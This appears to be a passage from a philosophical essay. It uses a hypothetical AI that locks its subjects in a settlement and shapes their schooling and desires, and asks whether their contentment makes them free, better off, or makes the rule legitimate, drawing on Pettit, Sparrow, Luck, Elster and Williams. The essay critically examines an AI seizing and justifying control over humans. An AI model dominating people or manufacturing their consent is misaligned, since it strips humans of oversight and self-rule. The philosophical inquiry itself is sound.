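He also feared that rulers would misuse the idea of self-control. They might divide a person into a rational higher self and an impulsive lower self, claim to know what the higher self wants, and force her to do it in the name of her own freedom. An AI could make this claim more convincingly than any human ruler, since it might predict better than Dara what she would choose after long thought. It could say that the girl at the gates was her lower self and the woman in the orchard her higher self. Even if the prediction were correct, the AI would still be deciding for her.

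John Christman's version of positive liberty avoids this by not appealing to a true self. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, a woman who conforms to a strict religion is free if she knew of other reasonable options, could really have taken them, and weighed them rationally. The Dara who studied life outside knew of other options and weighed them rationally, but the gates kept her from taking any of them. So even a theory of freedom that looks mainly at how desires form may count her as unfree.

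### Winning the AI's favour

Suppose the AI grows fond of Dara and opens the gates for her. Every door is now open, which Pettit thinks would satisfy Berlin. It does not satisfy Pettit, because a doorkeeper who can shut the gates again at will is still standing there. His argument against Berlin has the same form as the argument against Hobbes:

1. Suppose that a person is free in a choice as long as every option is open, whether or not she wants it.
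2. The AI opens the gates to people it likes and shuts them to everyone else.
3. While it dislikes Dara, she is therefore unfree to leave.
4. If she flatters it until it likes her, it opens the gates.
5. So she can make herself free by flattery, although the AI could shut the gates again whenever it chose.
6. That is absurd, so the supposition is false.

Pettit concludes that freedom requires a person's options to stay open even if the powerful party turns against her. Applying this to an option means asking how likely the AI would be to interfere if it were friendly, and how likely if it were hostile. Suppose a friendly AI would always let Dara leave, a hostile one would always stop her, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the AI is hostile.

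| Dara's position | Chance that the AI stops her (Hobbes) | Chance that it would stop her if she tried (Berlin) | Chance that it would stop her if she tried and it were hostile (Pettit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates locked, 0.6 chance that she tries to leave | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates locked, and she is content to stay | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates open by the AI's favour, 0.6 chance that she tries to leave | 0.012 | 0.02 | 1 |
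| The AI has no power over the gates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Contentment makes the subjects freer only by Hobbes's definition of freedom, while the AI's favour also makes them freer by Berlin's. They become freer by Pettit's definition only if somebody takes away the AI's power to block their choices or gains control over how it uses that power.

Danaher (2013), in *Freedom*, finds the argument about flattery less compelling than the one about changing one's wants. He observes that winning people over can give a person more options without implying that she was unfree, as when someone charms a friend into taking her on a hike. He thinks the difference lies in the surrounding institutions. The wives whom Mary Wollstonecraft described in the eighteenth century needed their husbands' permission for almost everything, whereas the hiker can do most things without asking her friend.

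The flattery case also seems less absurd because winning the AI over opens the gates and lets Dara walk out, whereas they stay closed if she only stops wanting to leave. It is hard to deny that she has gained something by flattery. If the AI let her go and could never reach her again, even Pettit would have to agree that flattery had led to her freedom. His argument is strongest when she has to stay on good terms with the AI wherever she goes, as she would if it ruled everywhere.

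### Freedom measured without domination

Defenders of negative liberty have also tried to explain, without adopting Pettit's definition, what is bad about depending on a ruler's goodwill. The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, measure a person's overall freedom partly by the combinations of actions open to her. For example, Dara might praise the AI or keep quiet on Monday, and leave or stay on Tuesday, which makes four combinations. If the gates are locked, the two that end in leaving are closed. If the AI opens the gates only to people who praise it, she cannot keep quiet and then leave, so one is closed. If nobody controls the gates, all four are open.

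On this measure, wanting less does not make Dara freer, because the number of combinations open to her does not depend on which one she prefers. Flattery need not make her freer either, because praising the AI and leaving is a combination that was already open to her. She is still less free than someone who can leave without praising anybody, which is much of Pettit's complaint.

Carter and Kramer also consider how likely other people are to interfere if a person tries to do something. They hold that arbitrary power makes people less free because, other things being equal, it makes interference more likely. Goldwater, who also defends the view that freedom is the absence of interference, argues that supposed examples of unfreedom without interference actually involve interference. This is plausible for a slave with a mild master, because the master's mood can change and everyone knows what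 he may do when it does.

If an AI had very stable goals and wanted people to do as they liked, it might be less likely to interfere with them than any elected government. Carter and Kramer would then have reason to call its subjects freer than the citizens of a democracy, while Pettit would still call them unfree. All three would agree about Dara, because her AI actually keeps the gates shut.

Contentment could also affect freedom indirectly. If nobody had tried to leave for 50 years, the AI might stop guarding the gates and use its machines elsewhere. A person who then changed her mind could walk out, so on Carter and Kramer's measure her neighbours' contentment would have made her freer. Or the AI might keep the guards because contented people do not complain about them. Which is more likely depends on why the AI began guarding the gates, which its subjects may not know.

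### Power that nobody notices

Pettit's followers reply to Carter and Kramer that people are free only if interference is impossible, not just improbable. Taken literally, this is too strict, since a stranger could always attack someone in the street, so they require only that nobody be able to interfere with impunity. Critics answer that punishment never deters everyone, and that any large enough group could overpower an individual and escape punishment. These objections have less force in AI custody, because the AI could stop Dara's neighbours if they ganged up on her, but nobody could stop the AI.

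A newer reply matters more here because it might imply that contented subjects are free. The political theorists Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett proposed in 2019 that people may ignore the possibility of a hostile ruler if, roughly, public knowledge that the actual ruler is not hostile would make no significant practical difference. In a society that allows husbands to control their wives, an employer may offer a woman a job after learning that her husband is kind. Because that knowledge makes a practical difference, she is dominated. It would change nothing in present-day San Francisco, so a wife there is free.

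In a hypothetical settlement next to Dara's, the AI could lock the gates but would never want to, and everyone is content to stay. If the residents all learned for certain that the AI would let them go, they would behave as before. By Ingham and Lovett's test, its power over the gates can then be ignored and does not make them unfree. If a few of them had secretly been hoping to leave, they would leave once they learned this, and the same power would count as domination. So contentment again seems to determine whether the residents are free, even though the test belongs to a theory meant to rule that out.

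The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar example from critics of the test. A husband has unlimited power to keep his wife indoors, but she is terminally ill and deeply depressed, and everyone knows that she has no wish to go out. Learning that he meant well would change nobody's behaviour, yet he could still block any choice she made. The critics conclude that Pettit's followers ought to call her dominated. Lovett and Ingham have replied, and the debate continues.

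They could add that an AI ruler has many other powers. People who learned that it was harmless might stop flattering it, speak more openly or ask to change a rule, and then its power would not be ignorable. So the test would count people as free only if they were content in nearly every respect. But an AI that brought up its subjects might come close to making them that content, and it would be perverse to count them as freer the more thoroughly it had done this. If the test has this result, it is better to give it up than to call them free.

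### A friendly AI

Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to the hope that researchers could make a superintelligence safe by making it friendly. He argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, even if it consults people before it acts. People under another's power are free only if they can challenge how it is used and, in the last resort, overthrow whoever holds it, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence. Even if it was certain never to want to harm them, it could harm them if it wanted to, so they would depend on its will. If Sparrow is right, contentment could not free them either, because they would still be dependent.

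Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests this reasoning on God, whom the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a God must be perfectly good, because he knows which action is best and no irrational influence keeps him from doing it. But people cannot control how God uses his power, remove him or meet him as an equal. Luck argues that if those facts are reasons not to want a friendly superintelligence to exist, they are equally reasons not to want God to exist. Anyone who hopes God exists must therefore reject some part of Sparrow's argument.

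Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free. He imagines that humanity becomes so corrupted by luxury that it decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. A friendly AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen, while an AI that could act against them would step in. Luck thinks the second AI is plainly better, even though it dominates people. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while the AI can still interfere when that is right. He compares this with bringing up children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents must have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of intimacy and adequate care, but that parents should dominate them as little as possible.

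Luck accepts that the AI's subjects would lose some freedom, and he does not claim that they would be free. He argues that the loss need not be bad. Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. The two disagree mainly about how much freedom matters.

One objection to Luck is that preventing an atrocity does not require domination. People could authorise an AI in advance to block attacks on others, under rules they controlled, and on Pettit's theory this would not make them unfree. But the corrupted humans in Luck's story would withdraw this authority before they attacked. Pettit's theory does not easily solve this problem, because a check that people can remove may fail just when others most need it, and imposing a check they cannot remove is a kind of domination.

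Even so, Luck's argument does little to justify the AI's rule over Dara. The AI in his argument intervenes to save other civilisations, whereas hers stops her from moving house, changing a rule or having a child without permission. Optimal freedom could justify these restrictions only if they prevented something serious enough to outweigh them. The comparison with parents does little to justify them either, because children grow up and leave, and Luck notes that the vulnerability that may justify dominating children does not carry over to adults. He is also not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

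What such an AI would have to do also depends on its idea of freedom. If it followed Hobbes, it could succeed just by raising people to want very little, as could an AI that aimed only at their satisfaction. By Pettit's standard, it would have to remove the barriers to their choices and give up its power over them.

### The eyeball test

Sparrow supports his case with what Pettit calls the eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye because nobody has the kind of power over them that would make them bow and scrape. Sparrow says the test shows whether people feel dominated and, if they usually judge their relationships accurately, whether they are. An AI would probably have cameras instead of eyes, and he expects people would get little reassurance from looking into them. They would know that they survived only as long as it allowed, would try to please it as cats and dogs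 please their owners, and might live in fear.

Many of the contented subjects would feel nothing of the kind. Dara might look into the nearest camera as happily and easily as a dog looks at its owner. If the AI chose her schooling, it may have taught her to be confident with it because confident children were happier or easier to manage. She would then pass the test as a measure of feeling while misjudging her position. It is reasonable to assume that wives and employees sense their standing accurately when they have met people in a better position than their own. That assumption is least safe for someone who has never known anything else and was raised by the only powerful agent she knows.

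The pretender would do worse because she knows exactly what the AI could do to her, so she might look away or struggle to hold its gaze. An observer who relied on how people felt would conclude that she was the only one of the five whom the AI dominated. The Dara who studied life outside might pass for a different reason, since she knows how much power the AI has and has decided not to be afraid of it. Her courage is admirable, but it does not reduce the AI's power.

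A better version of the test would be whether Dara has good reason to be deferential, whatever she feels. As when judging her sincerity, it would help to know what happens to people who defy the AI, and whether anything besides its patience protects them. How other people treat her could also help, since people who depend on someone's goodwill tend to lose opportunities with everyone else. For example, a neighbour might decline to plan a journey with Dara because the AI could forbid it. But if all 20,000 people depend on the AI equally, nobody is treated better than she is, and she may never notice the opportunities she is missing.

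## Whether contentment makes the subjects better off

Dara could be unfree and still have a good life. She likes her friends and her work, which is not true of many free people. Whether her contentment makes her better off depends on what welfare is, and philosophers disagree about that.

It helps to compare three lives she might lead. In the first, she is in AI custody and content. In the second, she lives in the same settlement under the same rules but badly wants to leave. In the third, she has the same health, friends and work, but nobody has unchecked power over her, so she can leave, have a child or press for new rules. Keeping her comforts the same is artificial, since a free settlement might lack the AI's medicine, but otherwise the comparison would mostly be about the medicine.

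### How theories of welfare rank the three lives

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this theory, Dara is better off content than discontented. Whether she would be better off free depends on how she would feel. She might delight in a child, or lie awake over decisions that the AI now makes for her. If the balance were the same either way, a hedonist would have to say that the locked gates do not make her worse off.

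Other philosophers hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants, so they need a way to add wants up. In an invented example, Dara's wants are all equally strong. If she is content in custody, she has ten wants, and the AI satisfies them all. If she is discontented in custody, she has three further wants, which the AI refuses: to leave, to change a rule and to have a child. If she is free, she has come across more things to want, and she satisfies 16 of her 20 wants.

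| Dara's life | Satisfied wants | Frustrated wants | Share satisfied | Satisfied minus frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content in custody | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| Discontented in custody | 10 | 3 | 77% | 7 |
| Free | 16 | 4 | 80% | 12 |

She does best in custody if welfare is measured by the share of her wants that are satisfied, but best when free if it is measured by subtracting frustrated wants from satisfied ones. The idea that welfare is getting what one wants does not settle which measure to use.

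Adding up satisfied wants can also make an addiction count as a benefit. In 1984, Parfit imagined giving someone an addictive drug that brings no pleasure but makes him wake each morning with a very strong desire for more, and then supplying it free for life. If satisfied wants simply add up, the drug greatly improves his life, which is hard to believe. An AI could do something similar by giving children a craving for a certain song and playing it every morning. Parfit suggested counting only wants about one's life as a whole, or a large part of it, since most people would prefer a life without the addiction. This works less well for Dara, because she wants her life as a whole to carry on, and the AI may have shaped that want too.

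Some philosophers therefore count only the wants a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. In Peter Railton's version, the wants that count are those a fully informed Dara would want the actual Dara to have. The informed Dara might prefer a free life to any life in custody, yet still advise the actual Dara, who cannot get out, not to long for freedom. She would then rank a free life first, contented custody second and discontented custody last. But Dara might have to run her own life to know what that is like, and doing so would change her. Connie Rosati raised a difficulty of this kind in 1995. The better informed the adviser becomes, the less she may resemble the actual Dara, and the less clear it is that she speaks for her.

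The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner proposed in 1996 that welfare is authentic happiness. A person is happy, roughly, if she is satisfied with her life, and her happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous. Ignorance matters only if the truth would change her view of her life. The Dara who has never encountered the idea of another life may therefore be doing well if she would still be satisfied with the orchard after learning about the coast, but not if she wouldn't. The woman who studied life outside is well off if her books were accurate. For the woman whose schooling the AI arranged, the answer depends on whether that schooling left her autonomous. If it did not, her own judgment doesn't settle how well her life is going, but her life isn't necessarily going badly.

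On objective theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and some control over one's life. Dara has friendship and enjoyment in custody but not control. If she is discontented, she has less enjoyment, though she may understand her position better. Someone who valued understanding highly enough could judge her better off than a woman who is content only because she knows so little. On a mixed theory, a good thing benefits a person only if she also cares about it. Open gates would then do little for a woman who was indifferent to them, at least at first.

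Sen's capabilities are a special case, because they include options a person does not use. Sen contrasts fasting with starving. Two people may eat equally little, but the one who is fasting could eat. Dara could likewise spend her whole life in the orchard whether the gates were open or locked, but she could leave only if they were open.

| Theory | Ranking | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Discontented last; either of the others could come first | Only feelings count, and freedom may bring joy or worry |
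| Actual wants | Discontented last; the first place depends on the sum | Custody gives a higher share of satisfied wants, freedom more of them |
| Informed wants | Free, content, discontented | This assumes that an informed Dara would choose a free life |
| Authentic happiness | Discontented last, if the others are authentically happy | If her contentment in custody is not authentic, its place is uncertain |
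| Objective goods | Free, then usually content, then discontented | Both lives in custody lack control; contentment adds enjoyment |
| Capabilities | Free first; the other two roughly level | Liking the settlement does not make Dara able to leave it |

On most of these theories, a contented subject is better off than a discontented one, and an AI defending its rule would point to this. But that comparison only shows how much contentment benefits someone who already cannot escape AI rule. To find out what she has lost under that rule, one has to compare her contented life with a free one, and the theories disagree about that comparison.

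### Sen's objection to measuring welfare by satisfaction

Sen's hungry man who takes pleasure in small mercies scores high on satisfaction even though his life is bad. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams (1982) attribute this problem to how little information utilitarians use. They complain that utilitarians treat people much as an analyst of national petrol consumption treats petrol tanks, losing interest in each tank once he has read its gauge. Similarly, an official who knew only that Dara's satisfaction was 90 out of 100 would not know that the gates were locked.

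One possible repair is to say that a thing matters only if somebody wants it, but how much it matters need not depend on how strongly she wants it. Sen and Williams point out that this view implies a strange jump in value. Suppose Dara has a very faint wish for a child. Being allowed to have one could then be extremely valuable, but if the wish disappeared overnight, the same permission would become worthless.

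Their deeper objection is that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it. Someone under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to desire freedom, or may lack the experience to think of it. The Dara who gave up at 16 may lack courage, and the Dara who never heard of another life lacks experience. The missing desire doesn't show, in either case, that freedom would be worth nothing to her.

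The objection matters most when someone has help to give. Suppose a rescuer can improve only one of two settlements and chooses the one whose people complain more. If the people in the other have had so little for so long that they no longer expect anything, he will pass over those who need him most. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes* points out that if people's wants could adapt without limit, they would be satisfied whatever anyone did. An AI with that much influence over people could satisfy them equally well with a city or a prison cell, so their satisfaction could not guide anyone choosing between the two.

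A hedonist can partly answer this by saying that the hungry man still feels hunger, which a survey about satisfaction may not detect. The same reply applies to many of Sen's examples, because they involve illness, exhaustion or lack of food. They give us reason to distrust what people report, but not necessarily to reject the theory that welfare is a matter of feeling. Dara is a harder case because she is well fed and feels well, so if she is badly off, the reason is not a pain that the survey missed.

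### Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution

In his essay for Sen and Williams's collection, Elster asks whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the British people who lived through it. He supposes that industry gave people more but made their wants grow even faster. He only ranks the totals of satisfaction, so the figures below are invented to fit his ranking.

| Whose wants | Village life | Industrial life | A richer industrial life |
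|---|---|---|---|
| Those people have before industry arrives | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| Those people have afterwards | 20 | 40 | 70 |

Village life scores 60 and industrial life 50 by the wants people had beforehand, so by that measure they should stay in their villages. Industrial life comes out ahead, at 40 against 20, by the wants they had later. But the satisfaction they actually feel falls from 60 to 40. Elster imagines them saying "We were happier before we got these fancy new things", and adding that they would be miserable without them now.

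A utilitarian who can compare satisfaction across the two periods must prefer the villages, because satisfaction is higher there (60 against 40). One who knows only the order of people's preferences cannot recommend either, since the two orders conflict. Elster objects to both results. He thinks a small loss of welfare should not always outweigh a large gain in autonomy, and that anyone who disagrees should be willing to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

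The same figures could describe what happens when the gates open. Dara's satisfaction is 60 in the orchard. She sees the coast, learns to want a house there and cannot afford one. Her satisfaction drops to 40, but she would never want to go back. On Elster's reasoning, opening the gates might still have been right, but he would be defending it as a gain in autonomy that came with some loss of welfare. His example therefore doesn't show that contented people are badly off. If anything, it implies that they may be better off as they are, and that welfare is not all that matters.

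Elster admits a gap in the argument. The new industrial workers may have been frustrated because they wanted more, or because they wrongly expected to get it. A utilitarian could dismiss disappointment that came from a mistake. But hope and desire strengthen each other, so Elster doubts that anyone could separate these causes. The causes of Dara's disappointment on the coast would be just as hard to separate if travellers had told her that everyone there was rich.

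Elster argues that if people try a thing they expected to dislike and find that they like it, their new preference should replace the old one, provided it would not simply reverse when the thing was out of reach again. He also tentatively proposes a test for wants that have changed because the options changed. A preference may turn into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but a preference should not flip. For example, a free man might think it worse to be a guard in a concentration camp than a prisoner. Elster would distrust his preferences if, once imprisoned, he would rather be a guard than be free.

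At 16, Dara preferred life outside to life in the settlement. By this test, her later preferences are more suspect if she now insists that the settlement is better than if she has become indifferent, unless she has since learned something about the settlement. The test cannot be applied to the version of Dara who never had an earlier preference.

Adaptation may also be a poor route to happiness. Suppose that at 16 Dara rated life outside at 90 and life in the settlement at 50. If she comes to think less of life outside until she rates it at 50 too, she stops hurting but still rates her own life at 50. If she learns to love the orchard until she rates life in the settlement at 90, she stops hurting and gains 40. Elster makes this point in favour of deliberate character planning, and adds that happiness requires wanting some things one does not yet have. If he is right, people who want nothing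 more could be less happy than people with a few hopes. An AI that noticed this might give its subjects small things to look forward to while keeping the gates shut.

### In defence of adapted wants

Some philosophers think critics have been too hard on adaptive preferences. In *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), Bruckner argues that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing. Whether one is worth pursuing depends, in his view, on the person's own appraisal of it. Suppose a climber injures her back, comes to love the piano, and on reflection is glad of the change. It would be perverse to tell her that playing well does her no good because she took it up when she could no longer climb.

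Dara might appraise her love of the orchard just as favourably. An AI that shaped her wants could also have shaped her appraisal, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to call her autonomous but a less serious one for judging whether she is better off. Whatever shaped her, tending the orchard may be the best thing available to her now, and a rescuer who talked her out of loving it would not benefit her. But her appraisal compares the orchard only with what she knows, so we cannot infer from it whether some other life would have been much better for her.

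Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for the person who has it, depending on the point in her life from which one judges. The argument relies on transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change a person so deeply that she cares about different things afterwards. A future in which she no longer wanted to leave was a disaster for the girl of 16 at the gates, but the same preference may be good for her at 30 because it suits the life and the friends she now has.

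This means nobody has to call either the girl or the woman mistaken. It also gives little help to an AI that defends itself by saying she thanked it in the end, because the woman's thanks do not cancel what it did to the girl. The girl's horror also does not entitle a rescuer to remove the woman by force. Terlazzo's argument is harder to apply to the Dara who never wanted to leave. She has no earlier point of view from which her preference looks bad, so a critic would have to judge it from the point of view of a life she never led.

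Dale Dorsey, another American philosopher, takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Comparing Dara with someone who has the same want for a different reason shows the appeal of this view. Suppose a woman in Dara's settlement is timid by nature and would have wanted no say over her life wherever she grew up, so her want has not adapted to anything. If having no say is bad for Dara, it is presumably bad for this woman too, since it is unclear why the same want should do harm only when locked gates produced it.

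Dorsey's claim seems right about what makes a life go badly, but a want's history can still be evidence of whether the thing wanted suits the person. Someone who has always been able to travel and stays at home has probably found that home suits her. Nobody can infer this about someone who has never had the chance. Finding that a want is adaptive is therefore a reason to check whether the person is missing something, but it doesn't show that she is.

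### What disabled people say about their lives

Outsiders have often been wrong about how other people's lives feel. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox, because most observers would have expected these people to be miserable. Doctors seem to share that expectation. In a 2021 study by Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues, 82 per cent of the 714 American physicians surveyed said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people.

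These figures do not flatly contradict each other, since nearly half of the people with moderate to serious disabilities did not call their lives good. Other research compares feelings more directly. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) had kidney dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods repeatedly for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected them to be. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 who rated their well-being, 47 were happy and 18 were not, and those who had lived with the condition longer tended to be happier. However, only about half of the people contacted replied, and the unhappiest may have been the least likely to reply.

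People do not always adapt to their circumstances. Richard Lucas (2007) used long-running surveys in Germany and Britain to follow people from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their satisfaction with life fell considerably and, on average, recovered very little. Hope can also hinder adaptation. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2009) found that people with permanent colostomies grew more satisfied with their lives over six months, while people who expected theirs to be reversed did not. This resembles Laurin's finding that people more readily accept restrictions that seem certain to last.

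The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that people should generally believe what disabled people say about their own lives. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she defends the view that disability is a way of being different and does not by itself make a person worse off. Her critics reply that contented disabled people have merely adapted. Barnes answers that this begs the question, because critics can discredit a preference as adaptive only if they already believe the person has settled for something bad, and the testimony was supposed to help decide whether disability is bad. The critics' reasoning would also let a majority dismiss the testimony of any minority it pitied. For example, a society that thought gay people's lives were sad could dismiss every gay person who reported being happy.

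Barnes accepts that a disability can be bad for someone in particular respects. A deaf woman misses out on birdsong, for example, but it doesn't follow that her life is worse overall, and people who are not deaf miss out on things too.

Her argument does apply to Dara in one way. An outsider who says that Dara must be badly off because her wants are adaptive is assuming what he needs to prove. He has also never lived in the settlement, and he may focus on the gates and forget the friends and the orchard, much as doctors may focus on the wheelchair and forget the rest of a patient's day.

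There is better reason to doubt Dara's testimony than disabled people's. Most disabled people have heard all their lives that their condition is a tragedy, so when they say otherwise they are contradicting what they were taught. The Dara whose schooling the AI arranged is repeating what she was taught, and the AI benefits from her saying it. This reason for doubt does not assume that custody is bad, so Barnes's charge of circularity does not apply.

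Many disabled people who are happy with their bodies still campaign against buildings without ramps and employers who turn them away. Since the 1970s, disabled activists have fought to get people out of institutions where staff decided when they ate and whom they saw. They did not think that being able to live well with an impairment was a reason to put up with being managed. Dara's locked gates are much more like the institution than the impairment. Disabled people's testimony that they live well with their impairments is therefore a good reason to believe that she enjoys her life, but a poor reason to conclude that the AI's control does her no harm.

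### People who would not otherwise have existed

Suppose an AI chose Dara's parents because they were unusually contented, and that under any other policy different couples would have had different children, so Dara would never have been born. Since her life is worth living, the AI could also defend itself by saying that it has not made her worse off. Parfit called this sort of difficulty the non-identity problem.

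Gregory Kavka gave an example in 1982 that is very close to Dara's case. A couple who had not planned to have a child sign a contract with a rich man to conceive one and hand it over to him as a slave for $50,000. If the slave's life is worth living, the child is no worse off than if the couple had refused, because then the child would not have existed. Almost everyone still thinks the couple acted wrongly.

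The defence applies only to decisions that affect who is born, so it covers much less than it seems to. When the AI planned Dara's lessons, stopped her at 16 and kept the gates shut at 30, she already existed, and she could have had other lessons and open gates. Any of these acts can therefore make her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Similarly, the rich man in Kavka's story could not excuse each day of slavery by pointing to the contract. People do say that someone with a different education would have been "a different person", but they do not mean it literally, since that would imply that bad schooling never makes a pupil worse off.

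To judge the breeding itself, we can use Parfit's principle for comparing outcomes that contain different people. He suggested that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have worse lives than the others would have had. An outcome can be worse in this sense without being worse for anyone, but comparing the lives requires a theory of welfare. If welfare is pleasure and the AI breeds people who are cheerful by nature, the principle may favour the breeding.

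James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate someone's rights even if it does not leave her worse off overall. On this view, if people have a right to some control over their own lives, the AI wrongs Dara by creating her for a life in which it will deny her that control. She might answer that she is glad to be alive and waives the complaint. But she could be glad to be alive and still complain, as many people are happy to have been born and still hold things against their parents.

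### Suffering, lost goods and standing

Contentment helps most by reducing suffering. At 16, Dara was miserable because she wanted something she could not have, and she stopped being miserable when she stopped wanting it. This is a benefit on nearly every theory of welfare, however she became content. A rescuer who made her want it again but could not open the gates would probably make her miserable again.

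It is less clear whether contentment makes up for the good things she is missing, such as a child, a life on the coast or a say in the rules. If these would be good for her only because she wanted them, she loses nothing once she stops wanting them. If they are good for her anyway, she is still worse off without them but no longer notices. Being content may also make her lose more. The AI might let her have a child if she asked, but she does not ask, and by 50 it is too late. On the other hand, contentment can help her get more out of what is available, since a girl who has given up on the gates makes more friends than one who spends every evening there.

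Contentment does not change her subordinate standing. Pettit's arguments about the doorkeeper apply whatever her mood, and the AI can overrule her just as easily when she is happy. Philosophers could disagree about whether this standing lowers her welfare. On some objective theories it does, because being nobody's inferior is one of the things that make a life go well. On other views it is a wrong that need not make her life any worse, as when someone secretly reads a stranger's diary. The AI could end her suffering by cheering her up, and could restore some of what she has lost by permitting her to have a child, but her standing would change only if the AI gave up the power to refuse permission.

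## Whether acceptance justifies the rule or only prolongs it

Dara's contentment may spare her much suffering, but the AI could also claim that its subjects' acceptance gives it a right to rule. Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, gives a reason to reject this defence if the AI itself produced the acceptance.

### Acceptance that a ruler produces

Under what Williams calls the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that same power produced that acceptance. *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), gives a fuller version. Suppose one party has more power than another, and the weaker party generally believes a story that justifies this, but mainly because of the stronger party's power. Then the belief does not make the arrangement legitimate, and the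 arrangement is to that extent unjust.

Suppose the AI teaches that people nearly destroyed themselves when they governed themselves, and that only it can keep them safe. If Dara believes this because of the AI's power over her, her belief gives it no right to rule. The story might still be true, in which case the AI could try to defend its rule by citing what people had done, but not by citing Dara's agreement.

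Williams objects to coercion, which he thinks cannot justify itself, however effective it is. He does not think a system is unjust just because the story behind it is false. Everyone in a religious hierarchy may believe in a cosmic order that does not exist, without anyone treating anyone else unjustly.

Some rulers do not claim to be justified. Williams holds that a ruler owes people a justification if it coerces them and claims that they would be wrong to fight back. He contrasts such a ruler with the Spartans, who held the Helots in servitude as a conquered enemy. If the AI just locked the gates, as a zookeeper does, it would be using force without claiming authority, and Dara's contentment would have nothing to justify. The AI might still violate her rights, as the Spartans violated the Helots'. If it told her that leaving was wrong, it would owe her a justification even if she never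 asked for one, because rulers can train people not to ask.

### What "produced" must mean

Williams thinks the principle is sound but admits it is hard to say when power has "produced" a belief. Every state makes children go to school, and most schools teach children to think well of their country's institutions. If such teaching were enough to disqualify a belief, hardly any citizen's acceptance of any government would count. But if only threats and drugs disqualified a belief, an AI could avoid the objection by employing better teachers to persuade children to accept its rule.

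Excluding every use of power would not help, because good teaching is a use of power too. Pupils often come to class because they have to, and a good teacher gives them other reasons to listen. Williams calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction". He asks instead whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Most people who learned geography against their will would still believe what they learned.

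The answer depends on what else people believe when they consider the question. If Dara relies only on what the AI has taught her, almost any of her beliefs will pass. If she has to adopt a visitor's outlook, the test will just repeat the visitor's opinion. Williams therefore starts from people's own beliefs and imagines them reasoning step by step. In Dara's case, the steps would be roughly these:

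1. She believes that the AI's rule is just.
2. She realises that she believes this only because the AI taught her to.
3. She sees that the AI has the authority to teach her this only if its rule is just, so she cannot rely on that authority to show that its rule is just.
4. She sees that the AI could have taught her this even if it were false, since it benefits when she believes it.

By the end she has lost her reason for thinking the rule just. She has no similar reason to doubt her arithmetic, because the AI has no obvious motive to teach her false sums and she can check them with pebbles. It makes no difference whether the AI is sincere. A priest may sincerely believe that God gave priests their authority, but his pupils may still notice that he would probably believe this even if it were false.

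Williams goes further and says that such people have reason to reject the system, not just to doubt it. This may not seem to follow, since a bad argument for the AI's rule does not show that there is no good one. He could reply that the burden of proof is on the ruler because, without the story, Dara faces a ruler that is much more powerful than she is and gains from her obedience. That is reasonable, but the ruler might still meet the burden with an argument that Dara could check for herself.

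Another way to test acceptance is to imagine the ruler without its weapons. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, reads Williams as asking whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. For Dara, this means imagining the settlement with its food, school and orchard but no guards, which is easier than imagining her life without the AI at all. The test is still ambiguous, because the guards could leave tomorrow, after her opinions have formed, or they could have been absent since before she was born. Only the second version removes the influence the principle is about, and nobody knows what Dara would think in that case.

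### Acceptance as a side effect

Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle also catches people whom the ruler does not dominate. In the example, a ruler discriminates against one group, the outsiders. The rest of the population, the insiders, come to identify with the ruler and accept the ruler's justification only because of this loyalty. Their reasoning is plainly poor, and coercive power has produced their acceptance, but the ruler used that power on the outsiders, not on them. Aytac compares the insiders to someone who feels safer, and perhaps grows careless, after a police officer arrests an attacker. The arrest affects her, but the officer has not coerced her.

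Aytac therefore suggests adding a condition, so that acceptance would fail to count only if the power in question alone created it and the ruler exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept. Acceptance produced by compulsory indoctrination would still not count, since the state forces children to attend. Acceptance that depends on censorship would not count either, because a ruler who silences newspapers gains power over their readers and can use it at will.

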